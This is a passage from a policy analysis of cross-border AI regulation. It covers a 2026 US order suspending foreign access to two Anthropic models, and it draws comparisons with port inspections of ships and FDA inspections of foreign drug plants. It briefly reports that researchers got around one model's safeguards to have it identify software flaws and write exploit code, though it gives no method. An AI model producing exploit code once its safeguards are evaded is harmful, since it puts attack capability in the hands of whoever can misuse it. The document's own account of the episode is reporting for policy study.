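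Some of these threats work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has resisted more. It still fined X, and it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but European companies and governments had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. None of these disputes was mainly about safety testing for frontier models, which Washington might resent less than a tax or a rule about speech.

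China has retaliated partly with similar controls of its own. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods could need a Chinese export licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It then suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with Washington. If more countries adopt such rules, a server assembled in Mexico could need permission from three foreign governments. Acting with allies and keeping chip conditions narrow can reduce this risk, but probably won't remove it.

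### Rules from rich markets

A government needs a large market or control of scarce technology to bind developers abroad, and few countries have either. Ghana could copy the EU AI Act word for word, but a developer that disliked it would lose little by leaving the Ghanaian market. Applying national rules abroad therefore lets a handful of governments set terms for models used worldwide, and those terms could leave out other countries' concerns. For example, a company could pass every test the EU requires without anyone checking how its model behaves in Swahili.

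Aaronson finds that nationalist AI policies mostly help countries that already have the largest technology firms, and can make it harder for other countries to develop AI that suits their own people. Recognizing foreign rules doesn't necessarily fix this. Aaronson notes that by 2024 the EU had accepted the data-protection rules of only fifteen countries and territories.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues from the perspective of countries with little computing power. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with the processors used for AI. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so downloading an open-weight one is one of the few ways they can get a system to adapt and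 control.

If rich countries restrict those models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what was happening. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

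The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the restrictions' benefits. A duty to test a model also differs from a ban on sharing it. If Alibaba tested Qwen more thoroughly to satisfy the EU, a hospital in Recife could still download it and would get a safer model for free. The complaint about having no say is harder to answer. Gomes proposes an international body, loosely modelled on the nuclear agency, with technical checks built into chips. Rich countries could also give poorer ones a real vote on the standards and pay for tests in their languages.

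### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used its control over an American developer to cut off the developer's foreign users. The case was not about imposing minimum safety standards on foreign developers, but conditions on chips and cloud computing rely on the same power to cut off foreign customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way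 to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce that code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign attackers could still get from other models whatever the order denied them.

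The government's side is harder to assess because it did not publish the letter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer reasonably argues for acting early because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may be too late. But Washington had published no standard for which findings justified which restrictions, and foreign customers could not predict the order or prepare for it.

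On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos while the company negotiated wider access.

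European governments objected mainly to the discrimination. A Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 14 June 2026). Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called Europe "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that cutting off access could reduce the value of American AI companies (SecurityWeek). The leaders discussed giving access to "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI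 Access Restrictions*, 2026).

This case may not be typical. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm wrote with a colleague, suggests that Washington wanted to shut the model down for everybody and found export controls the easiest way to do it, so later restrictions may be narrower. A safety condition could also come with published criteria and a transition period. The November chip rule gives existing data centres 90 days, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice. Still, a buyer in Munich has to consider what a government could do as well as what it promises.

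### Did foreign buyers switch?

Many people predicted that the order would push buyers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes an analyst who expected the order to increase the scale of these models. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, but Zhipu also released a new model that day. The share price, too, is a forecast, because it reflects what investors expect.

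Much of the documented use of Chinese models began before the order. In the week of the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many developers' models, were all Chinese. Price is an obvious reason. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50, about fourteen times as much. A few days later, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon adds in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that Renault was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

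Some later evidence shows growth. Fortune (2026) reports spending data showing that, among American businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. But those platforms also serve non-Chinese models, the customers are American, and most of the period came before the order. Huxiu describes two companies that cut their costs by more than 90% by moving to DeepSeek, and reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software. The companies could have made these changes to save money rather than out of fear of Washington.

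The best evidence on ordinary European buyers, however, is Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (September 2026), which reported that German companies hardly used Chinese AI applications and that American providers were extending their lead. This can be consistent with the Siemens example, since a large engineering company can run its own models while most firms buy finished products. Some of those firms may use Qwen inside another company's software without knowing it. In a survey cited in Birchall's *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026), 43% of organisations said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

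European authorities have begun to look at the alternatives. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. Switching to Chinese models would not remove the political risk, because China is considering export limits of its own. The Decoder describes an expert panel's proposal that developers withhold the most sensitive models or offer them only inside China. European companies could keep running the weights they had already downloaded but would not get the next version.

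So far there is good evidence that the order alarmed European governments and executives, but little that it caused large-scale switching. Eighteen days was probably too short for that. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that the immediate economic harm was modest because comparable models remained available, but that it would grow if restrictions lasted. Each time a government uses chips or models as leverage, it should expect other countries to spend more on escaping that leverage.

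### Where the four positions part

Supporters of market conditions, chip conditions, recognition and restraint disagree partly about values, such as how much risk is worth taking. They also disagree about matters that evidence or law could settle:

1. **When a country makes entry depend on safety, do foreign companies improve their conduct or only their paperwork?** The case for market-access conditions needs real improvement. Ports have inspected foreign ships for decades, so there are records to examine.
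2. **Can a regulator find out what a company is doing in another country?** If it can do so only with the home government's help, recognition becomes much more important. Inspectors of drug factories and auditing firms have faced this problem.
3. **Do trade agreements allow a government to demand source code or access to a model before a sale?** The answer depends on the wording of the agreements and their exceptions.
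4. **Can a country bind a developer that has no customers, staff or money there?** If not, the case for restraint is strongest for exactly the developers that worry regulators most.
5. **How much can a developer achieve without the chips and cloud services that the regulating country controls, and for how long will that country control them?** Chip conditions are only as strong as the developer's lack of alternatives.
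6. **How much AI development moves abroad when a country tightens its rules?** A small amount of leakage would weaken the case for foreign reach as well as the case against a domestic floor, because a country could then regulate its own developers without losing much to rivals.

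## Whether conditional access changes conduct: port inspections of foreign ships

Shipping offers more than forty years of evidence on whether conditions on entry change foreigners' conduct. Ships that keep calling at inspected ports seem to get safer, though the evidence is weaker than the studies' large samples suggest. Inspections have little effect on ships that avoid those ports.

### How ports came to inspect foreign ships

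Every merchant ship has to be registered in a country, known as its flag state. Drame (2005), in *Port State Control as a Deterrent to Substandard Shipping*, explains that the flag state protects the ship against interference by other governments and in return must make sure the ship meets international rules.

Shipowners can choose which country's flag their ships fly. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Critics call these "flags of convenience". Panama began attracting American owners in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. Most owners came for low taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews, but some came because the registry rarely checked their ships. Registries depend on fees, so a strict one could lose customers to a lax one.

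On 16 March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship had an American owner and a Liberian flag, and France had had no say in its maintenance. Earlier that month, eight North Sea countries had signed a memorandum in The Hague, mainly about working conditions on board. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, trace port state control back to that document. After the spill, European governments wanted a broader agreement, and in 1982 fourteen of them began inspecting ships together under the Paris Memorandum. The memorandum now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

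A port is part of a country's territory, so the country's officials can board a foreign ship there without the flag state's permission. Baumgartner and Oliver explain in *Conditions on Entry of Foreign-Flag Vessels into US Ports* that international law presumes ports are open to merchant ships but lets governments set reasonable conditions on entry. They quote a US Supreme Court ruling that Congress may make entry depend on "submission to any liabilities it may consider good American policy to exact".

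Port inspectors mostly enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and crews' working conditions. They inspect a ship just as strictly if its flag state never joined a convention, a principle called "no more favourable treatment". Otherwise, owners could escape the rules by registering their ships in a country that hadn't joined.

### One inspection, from arrival to ban

Suppose a twenty-year-old bulk carrier registered in Cameroon is sailing to Rotterdam. Before it arrives, the Paris Memorandum's database gives it a risk score. Bulk carriers get two points, ships over twelve years old get one, and a flag with a very bad record adds two. Five points make a ship high-risk. A ship can also get points for a poorly performing management company, past detentions, and the private firm that certified it.

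The score determines how often inspectors come. Yang, Yang and Teixeira's *Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime* examines the regime that the Paris Memorandum introduced in 2011. Under that regime, a high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, a standard-risk ship about once a year, and a low-risk ship every two to three years. Owners of low-risk ships therefore save time and money.

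In Rotterdam, the inspector checks the certificates, then looks at the bridge, the engine room, the lifeboats and the crew's quarters. Inspectors call each fault a "deficiency". The crew can fix minor faults later, but the inspector detains the ship if a fault is dangerous. The main safety convention, as quoted by SWZ Maritime, requires the inspector to make sure that the ship "shall not sail until it can proceed to sea without danger". If the ship would otherwise earn $15,000 a day, a ten-day detention costs its owner $150,000 in lost income, on top of the repairs.

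The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.18%). Fire safety accounted for about one deficiency in six, more than any other category. Many deficiencies were physical, such as fire doors that did not work, but hundreds involved seafarers' employment contracts.

The results also count against the ship's flag. The Paris Memorandum takes a flag's inspections over three years (*N*) and an acceptable detention rate (*p*) of 7%, and puts the flag on its black list if detentions exceed this limit:

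*Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))

The last term allows for bad luck in small samples. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, well above its limit of 9.66 + 0.5 + 4.93, or about 15. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the limit for the white list, and flags between the two limits are grey.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
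| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama's place on the white list shows that the standard is not very demanding. Still, the three biggest open registries (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) are all on the list, and their ships accounted for 35% of inspections in 2025. An open registry is therefore no longer a reliable sign of a bad ship. These registries have a commercial reason to stay on the list, because only ships with a white-listed flag can qualify as low-risk.

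The Paris Memorandum also rates classification societies, the private firms that inspect and certify ships for many flag states. Shipowners usually choose and pay these firms, which tempts them to be lenient. Letting AI companies choose their own supervisors would create the same temptation. Over three years, faults for which the Norwegian-based firm DNV was responsible led to detention in 26 of 18,350 inspections. The figure was 35 of 342 for a group of small firms that the Memorandum lists together as "other". Publishing these figures doesn't remove the temptation, but it makes lenient certifiers easy to identify and gives shipowners a reason to avoid them.

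If inspectors keep detaining the ship from Cameroon, it loses access to the whole region. A ship with a black-listed flag is banned after its third detention within three years. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least a year, and later ones can become permanent. Members imposed 19 bans in 2025 and 45 over three years. Of the 45, 33 were for repeated detentions and 11 were because a ship had not gone to the agreed repair yard.

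### Do ships improve after an inspection?

The most direct evidence comes from Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, who followed individual ships from one inspection in Sweden to the next. Across 874 repeated inspections, reported deficiencies fell by 63%.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Inspectors look for ships in bad condition, and a ship caught at its worst will tend to look better at the next inspection, even if the owner does nothing unusual. Owners of the worst ships may also have stopped sending them to Sweden, which would remove them from the comparison. A crew that expects an inspector can also fix what inspectors usually check and neglect the rest.

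A similar doubt applies to inspection campaigns on a single topic. From September to November 2024, members paid special attention to wages and employment contracts, and detained only 30 of 3,863 ships for faults in that area. The Paris MoU takes this as a sign of good compliance, but it announces such campaigns in advance, so some owners may have corrected their contracts just for the inspections.

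Fewer accidents would be better evidence than fewer deficiencies. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, related inspections to accidents using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event varies with several factors at once. They could measure an effect on very serious accidents but not on serious or less serious ones. This is encouraging because very serious accidents matter most, but an effect across all three categories would be stronger support.

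Such comparisons are difficult because inspectors select risky ships. If they choose well, the ships they inspect will have more accidents than the ships they skip, and a naive comparison would make inspections appear to cause accidents. Researchers can adjust for age, type and flag, but not for everything inspectors notice when choosing a ship. Mejia and colleagues add that accident records are poor, that it is hard to link an accident to faults found months earlier, and that nobody records the accidents that inspections prevent. Uninspected ships are also not a clean comparison group, because their owners may still make repairs in case the ships are inspected later.

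Detention rates are even harder to interpret, because a rise could mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting. In the Paris region the rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. In the Black Sea region it reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. In the Indian Ocean, Mejia and colleagues counted 42,071 inspections from 2002 to 2009 and found a detention rate of 5.6% in 2002 and 10% in 2008.

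The Asia-Pacific group, known as the Tokyo MOU, is more confident and considers its success "proved" by a falling accident rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Ships also gained better navigation equipment over the same decades, so the correlation is weak evidence that inspections reduced accidents. The Tokyo MOU also reports that the number of under-performing ships has risen for three years.

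Taken together, these studies make it likely that inspections have a moderate effect on visiting ships. The strongest reason is that a detained ship has to make its dangerous faults safe, or go to a repair yard, before it can trade again. It is much less certain how much inspections improve owners' behaviour between visits.

### The American double-hull rule

Port inspectors usually enforce rules that most countries have accepted. The United States set a stricter rule of its own after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers trading to American ports to have double hulls, with a space between the cargo and the sea, and phased out older single-hulled ships by 2015. The law applied to ships of every flag, although no international convention then required double hulls.

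The world standard soon followed. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, required new tankers to have a double hull or an equivalent design. The United States still accepted only double hulls. After two more large spills, off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, European governments pushed for a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers, and the organization brought most of the final deadlines forward to 2010.

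The American double-hull requirement is probably the best example in shipping of one country raising a standard for everyone. America was the world's largest oil importer, and a tanker lasts about 25 years, so an owner ordering one in 1991 had to consider access to American ports until about 2016. A second hull is a permanent part of the ship, so a tanker built to meet the American rule has one wherever it sails. Inspectors can also see whether a ship has one.

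The American law may not have been the only cause, since the *Exxon Valdez* spill had alarmed other governments too. For a while, owners could also keep old single-hulled tankers on routes outside the United States. Until 2015, the law even let some of these tankers unload at a deepwater oil port off Louisiana or transfer their cargo to smaller ships well offshore.

### Fishing ports

A more recent test is the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016. It requires countries to inspect foreign fishing vessels at designated ports and refuse those with illegal catches. It had 84 parties in September 2025, counting the EU as one.

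In *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (2025), Elizabeth Selig and colleagues used satellite data to compare the behaviour of large vessels on the high seas in the five years before and after the treaty took effect. Stanford University's summary of the study, *More scrutiny of domestic fleets could help deter illegal fishing* (2025), reports that between 2016 and 2021 the share of the estimated catch landed in treaty countries doubled and the average distance to a port outside the treaty nearly doubled.

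Part of this change happens without any vessel altering its course, because when a country ratifies the treaty, every vessel that already unloads there starts landing its catch in a treaty port. The longer distances do make avoidance more expensive, since a detour burns fuel and the fish may spoil. But the researchers only measured where vessels went, so they can't show whether the vessels carried less illegal fish.

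Selig and colleagues also found a way for vessels to get around the treaty. A vessel can become domestic by taking the flag of the country where it lands, and inspections of domestic vessels can be less strict. Port visits to treaty countries by vessels that had changed flag rose by 30% compared with 2010–2015. The share of the estimated catch landed at domestic ports rose from 31% in 2016 to 46% in 2021. Vessels also change flags for lawful reasons, so these figures are better evidence that vessels could evade the treaty than that they did.

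The risk of illegal fishing may have fallen since the treaty, but it is unclear whether the treaty is the cause. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal fishing treaty is helping ports to stop illicit catch* (2026) reports that the risk has fallen steadily for treaty members since 2017, but has also fallen for non-members. Pew, which campaigns for the treaty, suggests that regional fishing bodies have spread similar measures to non-members. That is plausible, but a common cause unrelated to the treaty would produce the same pattern. The incentive to cheat also remains. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* attributes the persistence of illegal fishing largely to gains that far exceed the risk of penalties.

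Market power matters here as well as law. In *The shaky foundations of the FAO Port State Measures Agreement*, Serdy (2016) argues that many countries have given up their right to exclude foreign vessels by agreeing to old treaties or the trade rules on freedom of transit. Chile once closed its ports to European swordfish boats, and the EU later closed its ports to herring from the Faroe Islands. Both disputes ended on terms that favoured the EU, although it was challenging a port closure in the first and defending one in the second. Serdy suspects that market power decided both.

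### Ships that avoid inspection

An owner can look for a more lenient port, but this is difficult in Europe because nearly every port that can handle cargo for the mainland belongs to the Paris Memorandum, as MarineLink notes in *Paris MoU Detention Rate Dropped in 2023*. But *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found significant differences between countries within the region in how often inspectors found deficiencies and detained ships, based on 32,206 inspections.

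An owner can also change a ship's flag or classification society to lower its risk score. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* followed 7,500 ships over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to do both. Ships that had switched before were more likely to switch again. Inspectors can partly counter this because a ship's detention record stays with it under any flag.

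Enforcement can reduce illegal activity even when some operators evade it. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* reports that illegal fishing for toothfish around Antarctica fell substantially between 1995 and 2009, even as the remaining operators moved to new waters and registered their ships in countries with weaker oversight. Each move made illegal fishing less worthwhile, and fewer operators continued.

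Port inspections are harder to apply to the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil. Many are old, and some use false flags or forged certificates. They can load in Russia, sail past Denmark and France, and unload in Asia without entering a port covered by the Paris Memorandum. By the end of 2025, the EU had banned almost 600 ships linked to Russian trade from its ports, but a ban has little effect on a tanker that would not have called at those ports anyway. The Paris Memorandum acknowledges that such ships fall outside its regular inspections but still endanger the coasts they pass.

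Coastal countries have fewer powers over a passing ship than over one in port. In September 2025 French forces boarded the tanker *Boracay*, which they suspected of using a false flag, but it sailed again within days. European governments have therefore had to use sanctions, insurance checks and occasional boardings, all of which are more confrontational than a port inspection.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

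A ship has to come into port, where inspectors can board it, and most of the evidence is on board. An AI model can serve customers in Rotterdam from a data centre in Virginia, or be downloaded, while the records of how the developer tested it stay at head office. A regulator can examine the finished model through its ordinary interface, but this gives only a limited view from the outside.

Withdrawing a model from the EU is like detaining a ship, because the developer loses money until it fixes the problem. Lindgate, which earns €150 million a year in profit in Europe, would lose about €410,000 a day. But withdrawing a popular model would disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, far more than the few cargo owners inconvenienced by the detention of a bulk carrier. European port authorities detain about two ships a day without causing a diplomatic incident. The AI Office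 has not yet ordered a withdrawal, and developers may doubt that it would dare to order one.

Smaller penalties might therefore work better. The Commission could restrict a single dangerous feature, or hold back a new version while customers keep the old one. Such measures would be easier to use often and, judging by shipping, companies can take regular, moderate penalties seriously.

Port inspectors mostly enforce conventions that the ships' flag states have joined, so those governments have little ground for complaint. No such convention exists for frontier AI, so an American company can object to a European test by saying that its government never agreed to it. The double-hull rule, which the United States imposed on foreign tankers without an international agreement, is therefore a closer parallel than ordinary port inspections.

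Even that parallel is imperfect. A model's safety is harder to assess than the presence of a double hull, and it can change with the next update, while a double hull stays in place for the life of the ship. New models also replace old ones within a year or so, so a developer can reconsider whether to stay in the European market much more often than a tanker owner could reconsider the American one.

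The Paris Memorandum can rank flags because it has thousands of inspections, and it leaves out any flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years. Few AI developers release 30 major models in that time. A regulator could still publish each developer's record, but would have to rely more on judgement than on a formula to assess it.

The fishing evidence also suggests that if a regulator watches foreign developers more closely than domestic ones, a local company could put its own name on a foreign model and offer it as a domestic product. Applying the same duties to every provider in the market, as the EU does on paper, removes much of the advantage of doing so.

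### What would show that the EU's rules work

Four months of enforcement is too short to show an effect, but researchers could start collecting data now. They would need to run the same independent safety tests on models released before and after enforcement began. Some questions should be ones developers had not seen, because a company could otherwise prepare for the test as a crew prepares for an inspector.

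Measuring the effect of the rules would also require a comparison group. Suppose that developers with European customers fail 30% of the tests before enforcement and 15% afterwards, while developers without European customers go from 30% to 25%. The first group's failure rate fell by 15 points, but the second group's fell by 5 even though the rules had little force there, so the better estimate of the effect would be 10 points. If the second group had copied the first group's safety methods, the true effect would be larger.

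Random selection would be even more convincing. The AI Office could keep investigating the models that worry it most and choose a few others by lottery for a full evaluation. But the small number of developers would make an effect hard to detect. If serious failures appeared in 40% of models from developers the lottery had not picked and 20% of models from those it had, a study would need about 80 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting many smaller faults in each model, as Cariou and colleagues counted deficiencies on ships, would require fewer models.

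To separate conduct from paperwork, researchers should look at things that a developer cannot change by writing a better report. These include how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards, whether thieves steal its parameters, and whether the developer delays a release after a bad test result. Outsiders can see some of this, but only the developer's own records would show why a release was late.

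## Whether a regulator can inspect a developer abroad: drug plants and auditors

Two American bodies have spent decades trying to inspect companies' records and premises in other countries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medicine factories in countries such as India and China, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Both rely on the threat of shutting companies out of the American market. That threat is weaker when Americans depend on the product, and the board made almost no progress with inspections in China until the Chinese government agreed to allow them.

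### How the FDA gets into a foreign factory

A factory that makes medicines for the US market must register with the FDA and list its products. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 4,816 registered foreign drug establishments in September 2025, including makers of animal medicines. Each must also name a US agent, who passes on the FDA's messages.

The FDA can then ask to visit the plant. In the United States, its investigators present a formal notice of inspection, and a manager who refuses to let them in commits an offence. They generally don't issue the notice abroad (Sweeney, 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). They have no police power there, so a factory owner in Gujarat can turn them away.

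Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection, or refuses entry. Import Alert 66-79 (FDA, 2026) allows officials to detain drugs from such factories at the border without examining them or proving that they are faulty. A factory generally stays on the alert's list until the FDA has completed an inspection.

The same penalty applies to a factory that ignores a request for records. According to the FDA's warning letter *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), the agency emailed this Chinese manufacturer on 20 January and 4 February, then sent a written request on 2 March. The company's American agent asked for more time, but no records arrived. On 3 June the FDA put all the company's drugs on the import alert without sending anyone to China.

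### One plant, from request to import alert

The FDA's *Vikshara Trading & Investments Ltd* (2017) describes a more difficult case. Vikshara made medicines in Ahmedabad, India. On 25 April 2016 the FDA contacted the company to arrange a visit, and they scheduled it for 27 June. Nine days before that date, Vikshara wrote that its workers had gone on strike. It later added that they were blocking the entrance, and the FDA cancelled the visit.

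In August the company sent what it presented as proof, including resignation letters and a photograph of strikers outside the gate. But the FDA obtained evidence that the factory had been making drugs between 11 July and 9 August.

An investigator finally got in on 18 October. The lights were off, so the investigator did parts of the inspection by flashlight. Several storage areas were locked. Powder was caked on the floor and covered some finished products. Vikshara provided no production records that day. It promised to send them within days but had not done so by the following April.

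The FDA put the company on two import alerts on 8 and 9 February 2017, more than nine months after the first request and almost four months after the inspection. The company lost its access to the American market, but only after a long delay that it had gained with a false story and a photograph.

A company can also refuse only part of an inspection. When FDA investigators visited a medicine factory in Tianjin in March 2024, the company gave them translated production records with important figures blacked out, stopped them from photographing dirty machines, and kept them out of the manufacturing rooms (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA warns Chinese drugmaker for refusing access during inspection*). The FDA placed the company on import alert five months later. An AI company could similarly hand over test reports with important results left out.

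### How many plants the FDA reaches

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the FDA's foreign inspections for years. The figures below come from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) and cover US federal fiscal years, which end in September.

| Location | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 |
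|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |

The pandemic explains the collapse in 2021, but not why foreign inspections in 2023 were still 36% below their 2019 level. The FDA told the GAO that it was short of investigators. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of drug investigators and lost 105. In June 2024, four of its seven investigator posts in India were vacant, as were seven of its nine in China, where staff worried about arbitrary enforcement of security laws. New investigators may need two to three years to train fully, according to the GAO, so hiring eases the shortage only slowly. By October 2025, the FDA had 210 drug investigators, 20 of them in a group that specialises in foreign inspections.

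The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 546 foreign inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 540 the year before. These totals leave out inspections for new drug applications, so they are not directly comparable with the GAO's. The agency had about 2,580 foreign plants on its list, so at that rate it would inspect each one about every five years on average. The actual interval varies a lot because the FDA picks plants by risk.

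In 2016 the GAO estimated that the FDA might never have inspected about a third of foreign drug plants, roughly 1,000 of 3,000, down from 64% in 2010. The pandemic then created a new backlog. The Associated Press counted about 2,000 plants, in the United States and abroad, that had gone more than five years without an inspection by September 2024.

The FDA relied on 393 inspections by foreign regulators in fiscal 2025, under agreements like the EU–US one on medicine inspections. None of them took place in China or India, where the inspection gap is largest.

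### Heparin

The danger of an uninspected plant became clear in early 2008, when American patients had severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added a cheaper substance that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. The contaminated drug killed more than 100 people in the United States, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The number is uncertain because many patients were already seriously ill.

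The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient. Its staff had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. When investigators went to China to trace the contamination, two companies refused them full access, and the agency never established who was responsible.

Contaminated heparin passed the usual laboratory tests, which shows the limits of testing a finished product. An inspector at the plant could at least have asked where the raw material came from and how the company checked its suppliers, but might still have missed the contamination if it happened further up the supply chain. Similarly, when an AI model passes an external safety test, a regulator may also have to look at how the developer trained it, and even that may not be enough.

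### Does advance notice matter?

The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the agency has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. It did so because investigators need visas and translators, and a long trip could be wasted if key staff were away. But that much notice also gives a factory time to clean its floors and rewrite its records.

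In a trial that began in 2014, inspectors from the FDA's India office arrived at drug plants with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%. The agency ended the trial in 2015 without publishing an evaluation. The increase suggests that surprise inspections uncover more serious problems, but the inspectors may also have been visiting worse plants, and there was no proper comparison group.

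A second trial, which began in India and China in March 2022, should give a better answer. The FDA plans about 250 inspections with 72 hours' notice or less and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, and will compare the violations found in each group. Progress has been slow. By May 2024, investigators had started 110 visits at short or no notice, only 16 of them in China, where new visa procedures and espionage laws caused delays. The FDA also decided to send two people on each of these visits for safety, although most earlier inspections needed only one. The trial was about 61% complete in October 2025, according to Sweeney, and the evaluation was still under way.

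In May 2025, before the results were available, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced visits to foreign factories. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, complained that foreign companies had "enjoyed a double standard". The agency would also require investigators to refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. The FDA said it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies were warned of inspections in advance.

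The agency's own figures for medicines appear to conflict with that claim. In fiscal 2025, 21.6% of drug inspections in the United States had the most serious result, compared with 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. The announcement also covered food and other products, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The low Chinese figure could mean that the factories were good, that they had time to prepare, or that the FDA chose different kinds of plants to inspect. Only a comparison like the current trial can distinguish between these explanations.

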